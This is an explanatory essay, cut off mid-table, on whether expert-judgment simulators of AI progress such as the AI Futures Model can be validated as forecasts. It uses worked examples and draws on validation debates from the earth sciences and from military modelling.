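# Can judgment-based simulators of AI futures be validated as predictive instruments?

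## What a judgment-based simulator of AI futures is

A judgment-based simulator of artificial intelligence (AI) futures, or structured-judgment simulator, is a small mathematical model of AI progress whose structure or key inputs come from expert judgment. It uses explicit equations or rules to produce a set of possible futures with probabilities or dates. People who forecast AI often build such models. Some of the inputs are measurements, but others are the considered opinions of the modellers, or of experts they ask, because nobody has measured the quantity or because it lies in the future.

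The best-known current example is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first published in December 2025. It gives dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its makers base major policy recommendations on such dates. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and argued on that basis for pausing or markedly slowing frontier development.

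### A model small enough to work by hand

The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while a simpler companion model from August 2026 has three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the simpler model, which tracks only coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means AI provides no speedup, and the model assumes that the excess over 1x grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the present uplift is 2x, that the excess doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder exists once uplift reaches 20x.

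The excess today is 2 − 1 = 1, and at the threshold it is 20 − 1 = 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each that is about 21 months, which from mid-August 2026 leads to May 2028. Along the way uplift reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, and it passes 20x some five weeks later. In general,

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(A − 1) / (u − 1)],

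where u is the present uplift, d the doubling time of the excess and A the uplift at the threshold.

The arithmetic is correct, so the result depends on the inputs and the assumption of exponential growth. Kokotajlo had evidence for the 2x, but it is inconsistent. A study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Estimates also depend on what people mean by a speedup. In a separate survey by METR (2026), participants reported working a median of 3x faster with AI tools, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4x to 2x.

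The estimate of the doubling time started with Anthropic's staff surveys, which gave 1.25x and then, seven months later, 4x. The excess over 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned a model that was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and to his co-author Eli Lifland, whose subjective sense was that the excess doubles more slowly. The doubling time in the model is therefore a judgment, although it started from survey data. For the threshold, the full model gives 32x in the median case, which Kokotajlo lowered to 20x.

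Changing one input at a time shows how much each of these decisions matters.

| Input changed | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (2x, 5 months, 20x) | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2x, the top of the METR study's range | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4x, as in the Anthropic survey | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
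| Doubling time 7 months | 4.25 | February 2029 |
| Threshold 32x | 4.95 | September 2028 |

The 7-month row also has some support. Respondents to METR's survey estimated the AI-driven gain in the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. The excess over 1x therefore grows from 0.3 to 1 in a year, doubling about every 7 months. Varying only present uplift within the range of published estimates can thus move the date by about 20 months. The threshold matters far less because the date depends on its logarithm, so raising it from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months.

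### Question, structure, inputs, sampling, adjustment

The three-parameter model already has most of the parts of a larger simulator. It is used to answer a defined question (when will an Automated Coder arrive?). Its structure, meaning its equations or rules, is exponential growth up to a threshold. Its parameters are the numbers that a modeller puts into the structure.

The structure is also a judgment. Two or three survey points are not enough to establish that the excess grows exponentially, and in the full AI Futures Model the growth is not quite exponential, because the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the coding.

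Some parameters are based on much more data than others. Projections of near-term growth in computing power can draw on years of records. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had no reliable data for one input to its simulator, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*. The input concerns how quickly trained human judges can tell real text from machine-written text. Epoch AI used an internal poll and chose a distribution with a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. It calls this "perhaps the most subjective" of its parameters. The 85th percentile is about 30 times the 15th, so the estimate is less precise than the decimal places suggest.

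Modellers who are unsure of their inputs usually use Monte Carlo sampling. They give each parameter a probability distribution, and a computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the equations to find the date when the milestone arrives, and records that date. It repeats this with new draws, often thousands of times. The model's probability that the milestone arrives before 2030 is the share of runs in which it does.

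A small version of the model can be worked out by hand. Suppose a modeller fixes the threshold at 20x, judges present uplifts of 1.2x, 2x and 4x equally likely, and judges doubling times of 3.5, 5 and 7 months equally likely. That makes nine equally likely futures. The Automated Coder arrives in May 2027 in the earliest, May 2028 in the middle one and June 2030 in the latest. It arrives before 2028 in three of the nine, so the model's probability for that is one in three. If the modeller then gives the 1.2x estimate half the weight and splits the rest evenly between 2x and 4x, the probability drops to one in four, although nothing in the world has changed.

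More runs of a simulator make its output smoother, but they add no evidence. *AI Futures* (2024), an unsigned online study of AI's effects on society, reports 1.3 billion calculations in 21 seconds over the 64 combinations of six yes-or-no hypotheses. The results cannot be better founded than the probabilities and causal links used as inputs.

The modeler must also decide which inputs to correlate when sampling, since correlations change how often extreme dates turn up. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa samples the underlying quantities independently. The AI Futures Project correlates some of them, so in runs where AI gets better at coding quickly, it also tends to get better at choosing research directions quickly.

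The last step happens outside the model. The forecaster looks at the output distribution, thinks about what the equations leave out, and publishes something different: an all-things-considered forecast. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier. The resulting forecasts for the Automated Coder, all from one set of equations, were these:

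| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are 26 months apart, and the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. Anyone testing "the AI Futures Model" therefore has to specify whose parameters they mean and whether they mean the forecast before or after adjustment. Some adjustment may also happen earlier, since the AI Futures Project grants that its members may have unconsciously chosen parameter values that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

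### The family

The modern line of these models starts with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, projected when someone could do a training run that large, and arrived at a median of 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

In 2023, Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy kept the computation requirement and added a feedback loop. In Davidson's takeoff model, AI gradually takes over the tasks that make up AI research, and the faster research makes AI better at those tasks. The model returns both an arrival date (2040 with Davidson's original settings) and the time between partial and full automation. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes a public playground where visitors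 can enter their own parameters. Epoch's later model, GATE, also includes the rest of the economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. With median parameters, GATE gives an arrival date of 2034.

The timelines model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of April 2025, replaced the brain comparison with a trend in what AI systems can do. With median parameters, its dates for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger, fell in 2027 and 2028. Critics soon examined its equations in detail. The same group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the earlier model had. The group attributed most of the shift to changes in how it modelled AI's effect on research, and a smaller part to new evidence. Since changing the equations can move the forecast by years, the structure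 of such a model matters at least as much as its data.

Kwa's February 2026 model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters that METR describes as "basically educated guesses" from other timelines models and from asking around. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

*AI Scenario Simulator*, a web page last updated in March 2026, lets visitors adjust assumptions that its maker took from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and others. The ratings it displays for things like power and risk are hard to check against later events, so the tool is a borderline case under the definition.

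### Inside the AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version was based on the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and fits an S-shaped curve relating each system's success rate to the time people took. If the curve crosses 50% at tasks that take a person two hours, the system's 50% time horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is shorter.

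The model uses this trend to work out how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Effective compute is the stock of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it, and it serves as the model's general measure of capability. Progress then runs in a loop:

1. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.
2. Human and AI coding labour combine with computing power for experiments to set how many experiments a company gets through.
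3. The number of experiments, multiplied by "research taste", gives research effort. Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them.
4. Research effort R raises software efficiency S according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R, where β stands for how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.
5. Better software means more effective compute, and the loop starts over.

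The same equations apply throughout, but the authors divide the path into three stages by what drives progress. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI catches up with people in research taste, until a Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research. How long the second stage takes depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows progress.

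The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI without human researchers. Its pace depends partly on m, the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each round of progress takes less time than the last, even without extra coders or computers. If m is smaller, improvement from taste alone slows down, and further progress depends on more computing power. With Lifland's parameters in December 2025, m was above β in 38% of runs. In the median run, each doubling took about 20% longer than the one before.

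No one has observed a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the values that determine the third stage cannot be based on observations of one. When the model was released, its authors said that only some of the parameter values rest on empirical data. The rest are intuitive guesses, which visitors to the model's website can replace with their own. The evidence for one assumption, about how research taste varies between people, was a survey with 12 respondents.

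Data did not settle the first stage either. A central question is whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster, and Kwa found that changing the parameter that governs this could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The measured part of the trend has also shifted. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that in 2026 METR added longer tasks to its set, removed flawed ones and found a much faster pace. The article puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It is also unclear which time horizon, if any, amounts to an Automated Coder.

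For these reasons the August 2026 revision added two alternatives to the time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and each forecaster now chooses how to weight the three methods. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI itself, an outcome to which even their most aggressive August distribution had given a chance of under 4%. For the November revision, they kept the equations and the parameter distributions, discarded every run that did not match the new estimate, and took the dates from the remaining runs. The resulting median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They therefore no longer expect the May 2028 date in the worked example, though the example still shows how such a model works.

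### Surveys, markets, stories and artificial societies

An expert survey asks people for probabilities directly, without using a model to calculate them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely a more than threefold acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Nobody else can change one assumption in the respondents' reasoning and recompute the answer, however good that reasoning is. Answers can also vary widely with the wording. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for the automation of every human occupation. Prediction markets are just as opaque. The price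 of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as a probability, but it doesn't show how the traders reached it.

Written scenarios, by contrast, describe mechanisms in detail but give few probabilities. AI 2027 is easy to misread on this point because the name covers both a story and the numerical forecasts in its supplements. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the story in *AI 2027* (2025) period by period, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, and described it as one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AIs would end up with the particular goals they have in the story. A story made of many such details is very unlikely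 to come true as a whole, even if each detail is well judged.

Some scenario projects come close to being simulators. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five futures. To build them, the team defined nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and grouped the rest. This is structured expert judgment, but the team assigned no probabilities to the combinations and the Centre describes the scenarios as "not predictive", so it would be a mistake to score them as forecasts.

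Simulations populated by language-model agents also differ from judgment-based simulators. Their builders give language models the roles of residents, officials or firms and let them interact. A well-known Stanford experiment simulated a small town with 25 such agents. The results depend on how the language models behave, and validating them means checking whether the agents act like the people they represent. In a judgment-based simulator, the doubtful parts are explicit equations and numbers that somebody chose.

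That openness is an advantage, though it can lead readers to mistake the output for a measurement. A predictive instrument is a fixed procedure that other people can run and score, with a stated subject, inputs, outputs, time range and expected error. Anyone can run the AI Futures Model, but its equations cannot supply the expected error, and its procedure has changed twice within a year of its release. Can a model whose decisive inputs are judgments be validated as a predictive instrument, and what evidence would that take?

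## What it means to validate a predictive model

Whether judgment-based simulators can be validated depends on what "validate" means, and modellers use the word in conflicting ways. Some call a model validated if its program runs correctly, others if it reproduces old data or if experts find it reasonable. A model can meet all three standards and still forecast badly.

### Verification, fitting, confirmation, validation

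Verification means checking that a program does what its designer intended, as in the official US Department of Defense definitions that Youngblood reproduces. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) separates mechanical errors, such as ordinary bugs, from errors of program logic, which may appear only in unanticipated circumstances. Working through the three-parameter uplift model by hand and getting May 2028 is a small example of verification, but it is not evidence about whether an Automated Coder will exist by that date.

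Parameter fitting means adjusting the numbers in a model until its output agrees with a set of data. Many modellers call this calibration, but forecasters use that word for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A good fit is weak evidence for a model, because a modeller can adjust it to fit the available data even when its hypotheses are known to be questionable (Jebeile and Barberousse 2016, *Empirical agreement in model validation*).

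An observation confirms a model when it agrees with what the model implies and so lends the model some support, whether strong or negligible. Validating a model means showing that it performs well enough for a stated use. For a predictive model, this requires showing predictive validity, which is accuracy on outcomes that were unknown when the forecast was fixed.

An invented example shows how the four differ. Suppose the best AI system solves 2% of a new benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in the first year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third. A modeller writes a program in which the score doubles every year, and promises that its predictions will be within 3 percentage points of the actual score in each of the next three years.

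| Year | Model | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% |
| 5 | 32% | 25% |
| 6 | 64% | 40% |

The program passes verification because it doubles the score each year as intended. It fits the first three years perfectly, and year 4 confirms it, with a forecast only 2 points off. But it misses by 7 points in year 5 and 24 in year 6, so it fails validation. In year 7 it would forecast an impossible score of 128%. The actual scores in the example follow an S-shaped curve that also rounds to 2, 4 and 8 in the first three years, so the modeller could not have used the early data to choose between the two curves.

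After the miss in year 5, the modeller might slow the doubling until the program fits all five years better. Because the new version was adjusted to fit those years, none of them count as successful predictions, and it has no track record yet.

### Kinds of validity in psychological testing

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of test validity. A test has face validity if it looks reasonable to people who know the subject. It has content validity if it covers the relevant material, which a mathematics exam on fractions alone does not. It has construct validity if it measures the underlying trait it is supposed to measure, such as anxiety. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later outcome, as when an aptitude test forecasts job performance.

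The makers of a simulator of AI futures can establish face validity fairly easily by showing it to other forecasters and asking whether it looks right. But those forecasters often share the views of the people who supplied the numbers. *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Davis, 1992), a RAND Corporation study of military simulations, accepts that for some models the best available check is whether they accurately reflect the judgments of particular experts. A model can pass this check and still be wrong, because the experts may be mistaken. Davis's example of a mistaken consensus is Ptolemaic astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

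Content validity depends on how well a model covers the factors that affect what it predicts. The AI Futures Model covers computing power, coding labour and research taste, but Lifland had to allow for shortages of training data outside the equations, and the group's November 2026 forecast holds only if companies do not deliberately slow down. A simulator could therefore cover technical progress well but still have poor content validity for actual arrival dates, which also depend on politics and business.

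Construct validity is mostly a problem for the model's inputs. The participants in METR's survey, for instance, reported a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work. At most one of these is the quantity that drives research progress, and a modeller who picks the wrong one can get the date wrong even with excellent survey data.

Predictive validity matters most here and is the hardest to establish. An employer can compare the test scores of hundreds of applicants with their later performance. But there is only one future of AI, so a simulator's makers can get repeated trials only by forecasting many different quantities, or the same quantity at many different times.

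A model with convincing parts may still predict poorly. Davis distinguishes descriptive validity (the model explains events after they have happened), structural validity (it has the right parts and processes) and predictive validity. He argues that the three are more or less independent and gives examples of every combination. A regression that forecasts next week's weather from today's weather and the month can be useful although it contains nothing about how weather works. A good model of a military campaign may have the right parts and explain the outcome afterwards, but be unable to predict it because nobody knew beforehand how well the enemy would fight. Likewise, a plain trend line might forecast AI progress better than a simulator with a much more convincing account of AI research.

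### The argument that validation is impossible

The best-known case against validation comes from the earth sciences. In the early 1990s, models of groundwater and geochemistry were part of the debate over whether a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, could hold nuclear waste safely, and official bodies wanted to know whether the models could be trusted. The International Atomic Energy Agency had defined a validated model as one that gives a good representation of the actual processes in a real system. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied that nobody could establish that a model does this. They also used "verification" more broadly than programmers do, to mean demonstrating that a model is true.

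Their argument has three premises.

1. *Natural systems are open.* A model leaves out some influences, and its inputs are incompletely known. The authors illustrate this with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the writer is out, because her mother has died. The statement was an honest one, but it did not cover everything that could happen.
2. *Different models can give the same results.* If two models fit the data equally well, the data cannot decide between them. Two errors within one model can also cancel out, so that a faulty model looks correct.
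3. *A correct prediction does not prove a model true.* The inference "if the model is true, we will observe this; we observe it; therefore the model is true" is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. The writer may be at home revising on a sunny day because the paper is important.

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models of natural systems cannot be verified or validated. Observations can only partially confirm a model, and its main value is heuristic. It helps researchers decide what to study next, challenge existing ideas and explore "what if" questions.

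#### Openness

The first premise is especially true of AI development. *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, a later chapter by Oreskes, describes three ways in which a model is open, and a judgment-based simulator is open in all three. Its makers may have framed the problem wrongly, for instance by leaving out government intervention. Its equations may describe the process badly, since nobody has established that AI takes over coding along an S-shaped curve. Its inputs may also be poor, like the estimate of how research taste varies, which is based on 12 survey responses. People who read AI forecasts may also act on them, a difficulty that groundwater models mostly lack. If the AI Futures Project's forecast persuades companies to pause, the date it gives will be wrong partly because of the forecast itself.

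But openness cannot by itself rule out validation, because almost every system is open. Oreskes notes that even a card game is a closed system only if nobody cheats. Casinos still predict their takings well, because cheating is rare enough to matter little. A forecaster needs to know how much the omitted influences are likely to change the outcome over the forecast period, and for AI that varies a great deal. A new law could delay superintelligence by a decade, but it is less likely to change an existing system's score on a test next month.

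Openness also makes a failed prediction harder to interpret. Copernicus's theory implied that the stars should appear to shift as the Earth moved. Sixteenth-century astronomers looked for this shift and found none, and many rejected the theory. It was right about the Earth's motion, but the stars were much farther away than people assumed, and the instruments of the time could not detect so small a shift. A missed date for the Automated Coder would be similarly ambiguous, because the growth equation might be wrong, or only the threshold, or the estimate of present uplift.

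#### Rival models

The second premise clearly applies to AI forecasting. Exponential and somewhat faster growth in time horizons can both fit the existing measurements, and Kwa found that the choice between them can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder by two decades. Adding detail to a model does not necessarily help. Oreskes describes a "complexity paradox" in which including more of the processes that modellers believe to be at work makes a model more realistic but makes it harder to tell whether a test of it means anything. She cites work on ecological models in which extra variables reduced systematic bias but their measurement errors accumulated. The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and the simpler model has three, so the full model can reach the same output in many more ways.

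Still, rival models create a problem for forecasting only when their forecasts differ. In the benchmark example, the forecasts from doubling and the S-shaped curve are 2 points apart in year 4, so someone who needs only a rough figure for that year can use either. By year 6 they are 24 points apart, but by then forecasters can tell from new scores which model is better. The second premise is therefore a serious objection to trusting long-range forecasts, but a much weaker one to trusting forecasts close to the data.

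#### Affirming the consequent

As logic, the third premise is beyond dispute. It refutes the claim that a successful forecast proves a model true, but a correct forecast can still be evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the outcome would have been if the model were wrong. In odds form, Bayes' rule says

odds on the model after the outcome = odds before × P(outcome if the model is right) / P(outcome if it is wrong).

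Suppose someone thinks a simulator has a 20% chance of being roughly right, which is odds of 1 to 4. The simulator assigns a 90% chance to an event that would have only a 30% chance if the simulator were wrong. If the event happens, the odds that the simulator is roughly right triple to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the event would have had an 85% chance even if the simulator were wrong, the same success raises the probability only from 20% to about 21%. "AI will be better at coding next year" is a forecast of the second kind, because almost every model of AI implies it and its success would therefore add little support for any of them.

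Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model can be confirmed by degrees. They write that more numerous and varied confirming observations make it more probable that the model's conception of the system is not flawed. They object to turning this into a yes-or-no certification, especially when public safety depends on it.

#### Does the conclusion follow?

The three premises together show that nobody can prove a model of an open system true. Validation is impossible only if it requires such a proof, and most modellers who use the word today require less. Nordstrom (2012), reviewing the dispute in geochemistry, writes that the usual meaning of validation may be common in engineering and useful in law but is contrary to scientific practice. So part of the disagreement is between professions that want different things from a model.

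Oreskes and colleagues also have empirical evidence, which is harder to dismiss than their logical argument. Hydrologists had checked the forecasts of groundwater models, including some described as validated, against what later happened. A review of five such studies found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it, and in several cases they had fitted the model to a short run of data that did not cover the range of natural conditions. A simulator of AI progress could easily fail in the same ways. But checking a forecast against the outcome is itself a validation test, and one that a model could also have passed. These failures are a reason to require such tests before trusting a model, and to distrust a good fit to past data.

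### Fitness for a stated purpose

Rykiel answered Oreskes and colleagues by giving up truth as the standard. He considers a model validated if it is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements. The modeller has to state the model's purpose, the criteria it must meet and the context in which it should work. For instance, a model of the vegetation on Mount St Helens might assume that the volcano does not erupt. Its makers could validate it for ordinary years. An eruption would not show that they had been wrong to do so, but they would need to validate the model again afterwards.

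As a first proposal for ecology, Rykiel suggests requiring that a model's most important outputs fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. He also separates a model's performance from its scientific content. A model can predict well even if some of its mechanisms are wrong, so passing a performance test does not establish that the mechanisms are right.

The philosopher Wendy Parker takes a similar position on climate models, known as the adequacy-for-purpose view. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), she argues that scientists already know their climate models are false in some respects, so they should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A modeller who reports a good match with past temperatures then has to explain why that match makes the model more likely to be adequate for, say, forecasting rainfall. In the same way,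 if an AI simulator had tracked computing power well, its makers would have to explain why this was evidence about the date of the Automated Coder.

In a related account from *The Experimental Side of Modeling*, a collection on the philosophy of science, validating a model means confirming a hypothesis about how it relates to the world, given the researcher's goals.

Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply and were not satisfied by it. They objected that a model may be adequate for complying with regulations, but the regulations may themselves be inadequate. A modeller who misses a demanding target can also replace it with a more lenient one, and then somebody has to decide what is acceptable. This is a weakness, because any forecast is fit for purpose if the tolerance is loose enough. A forecast that gives the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving between 2027 and 2070 may well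 be right, but it is of little use to a government deciding whether to act this year.

A model's purpose limits how much error its validation criterion can reasonably allow. If a regulator needs two years to prepare for a milestone, a forecast that is routinely five years late is not good enough, even if the modeller's criterion allows it. The modeller also has to state the criterion before the outcomes arrive, and users should have a say in it because they bear the consequences of errors.

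### When is validation possible at all?

A sensible standard is useless if the subject does not allow anyone to apply it. RAND's analysts had met this problem in combat models. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, wrote that the central models of combat were arguably almost entirely unvalidated and that most would never be susceptible to adequate validation, though they still had legitimate uses. A year later, James Hodges and James Dewar set out, in *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992), what a situation must be like before anyone can validate a predictive model of it:

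1. People can observe and measure it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It also stays constant across variations in conditions that the model does not specify.
4. It allows people to collect ample data for testing predictions.

The motion of the planets meets all four, and a future war between two countries that have never fought meets hardly any. AI development falls somewhere in between, depending on which part of it one wants to forecast.

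Benchmark scores, company revenue and computing power are measurable, although outsiders have to estimate some of them. Coding uplift is harder to measure, as the conflicting estimates of it show. The Automated Coder milestone is harder still, because its definition rests on a hypothetical choice between engineers and AI. No company is likely to face that choice, and its managers might disagree about the answer. Two honest observers could therefore date the milestone's arrival many months apart, which limits how precisely anyone can check a forecast of it.

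**Constant structure over time.** The system must keep following the same laws even as the numbers change, as happens when planets move. The trend in AI time horizons has been less regular. METR's estimate of the doubling time has roughly halved, and because METR also changed its tasks, it is hard to tell how much of that change came from AI progress.

The AI Futures Model uses the same equations before and after AI takes over research. If those equations are right, the underlying structure stays constant even though the trend bends. But today's data can test only the parts of the equations that matter today. The pace of the third stage depends partly on m, the rate at which AI's research taste improves. While people still choose most of the experiments, AI's research taste has little effect on progress, so versions of the model with very different values of m give nearly the same forecasts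 for that period. Years of accurate forecasts in the first stage would therefore leave the third almost untested. The model's most dramatic forecasts are for the period when, according to its makers, AI replaces human researchers as the main driver of progress.

**Constancy under unmodelled conditions.** Wars, export controls, a collapse in investment or an agreed pause could all change the pace of AI development, and most simulators do not specify them. Modellers forecasting the next few months can usually assume that such conditions will stay roughly the same, but that assumption is much less safe over ten years. They can make a forecast conditional on, for example, no deliberate slowdown, but if a slowdown happens, they can no longer test the forecast.

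Validating a predictive model takes more outcomes than people tend to expect. A forecaster whose stated 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time has about a 19% chance of getting at least four of five independent forecasts right, and so of looking well calibrated. With twenty forecasts, the chance of getting at least sixteen right is about 0.6%. The arrival of the Automated Coder can supply at most one outcome. Benchmark results come out often enough to supply twenty, although they are not fully independent, because one improvement in training methods can raise many scores at once.

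Bigelow and Davis (2003) point out in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* that validation is relatively straightforward when a model rests on settled theory and reliable data, but that planners often have neither. A 1996 RAND report by Dewar, Hodges and colleagues distinguished strongly from weakly predictive models, as Millar, Blake and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Sources of Unresolvable Uncertainties in Weakly Predictive Distributed Virtual Environments*. Strongly predictive models have been shown to forecast outcomes with high accuracy. Weakly predictive models describe some elements of the real system but have substantial uncertainty in their parameters or structure, so analysts should take care not to overstate their credibility. A simulator of AI futures starts in the weak category, though a good enough record could move it into the strong one for some of its outputs.

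### A working definition

A predictive model can be valid only as an instrument for a specified quantity, time range and use. It is valid in this sense if a fixed version produced forecasts that were recorded before the outcomes were known, and those forecasts met an accuracy requirement set in advance for that use, on enough outcomes to make luck an unlikely explanation. The result holds only while the conditions of the test persist.

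Validation applies to a fixed version of a model, so if the AI Futures Project changes its model's equations or how it weights its methods, the old version's record does not automatically apply to the new one. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast is also a different instrument from the model's raw output, because it depends on Lifland's own judgment. Davis would have accepted assessing the forecaster as well, and remarks that it may be more important to assess the people and organisations using a model than the model itself.

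A simulator can be valid for one purpose and not another, as a numerical example can show. Suppose a simulator forecasts AI time horizons, and the next doubling takes 4 months. In version A, every later doubling also takes 4 months. In version B, each takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose also that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at practically every intellectual task, arrives after 30 doublings. The number 30 is arbitrary, but any simulator that gives a date for superintelligence needs some such threshold.

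| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in time horizon after 1 year | 8-fold | 10.5-fold |
| Time until 30 doublings | 10 years | 3.2 years |

Suppose a company uses the simulator to decide how long the tasks in next year's tests should be, and only needs the forecast to be right within a factor of two. If the true value lies between the two versions' forecasts, both pass. If enough one-year forecasts pass, on enough different sets of tasks, the company could reasonably call the simulator valid for next year's benchmark results without learning which version is right.

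A government that wants to know when superintelligence will arrive cannot rely on that record. The tolerance that was harmless for the company allows both a version that predicts 3 years and one that predicts 10. Longer tests would help, because after two years the versions are more than six-fold apart and the measurements would probably rule one out. The tests would still not show whether the surviving pattern continues once AI does most of the research, or whether 30 doublings was the right threshold.

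## Internal consistency and what it leaves untested

Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 until 2035, so simulator developers often support such forecasts with checks that don't depend on outcomes. Each of the five common checks can expose a fault, but a simulator can pass them all and still be wrong.

| Check | What passing it rules out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities obey the rules of probability | Forecasts that contradict each other | Whether the probabilities are anywhere near right |
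| The storyline contains no contradictions | Futures that could not happen | How likely a possible future is |
| The output stays stable when inputs change | A result that hangs on one doubtful number, within the ranges tried | Errors in the equations, or in anything nobody varied |
| Experts agree | One person's slip or eccentric opinion | An error that the experts share |
| Several methods agree | A fault confined to one method | A fault in the data, equations or judgments that the methods have in common |

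### Why coherence matters

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. One rule is that an event cannot be more likely than another event that includes it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 but only a 30% chance by the end of 2030. These probabilities are incoherent, because anything that arrives by the end of 2028 has also arrived by the end of 2030.

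The mistake costs the forecaster something whatever happens. Let the penalty for each probability be its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing both figures with 40% lowers the total penalty in every possible case:

| What happens | Penalty for 50% and 30% | Penalty for 40% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives by the end of 2028 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
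| Arrives in 2029 or 2030 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Does not arrive by the end of 2030 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

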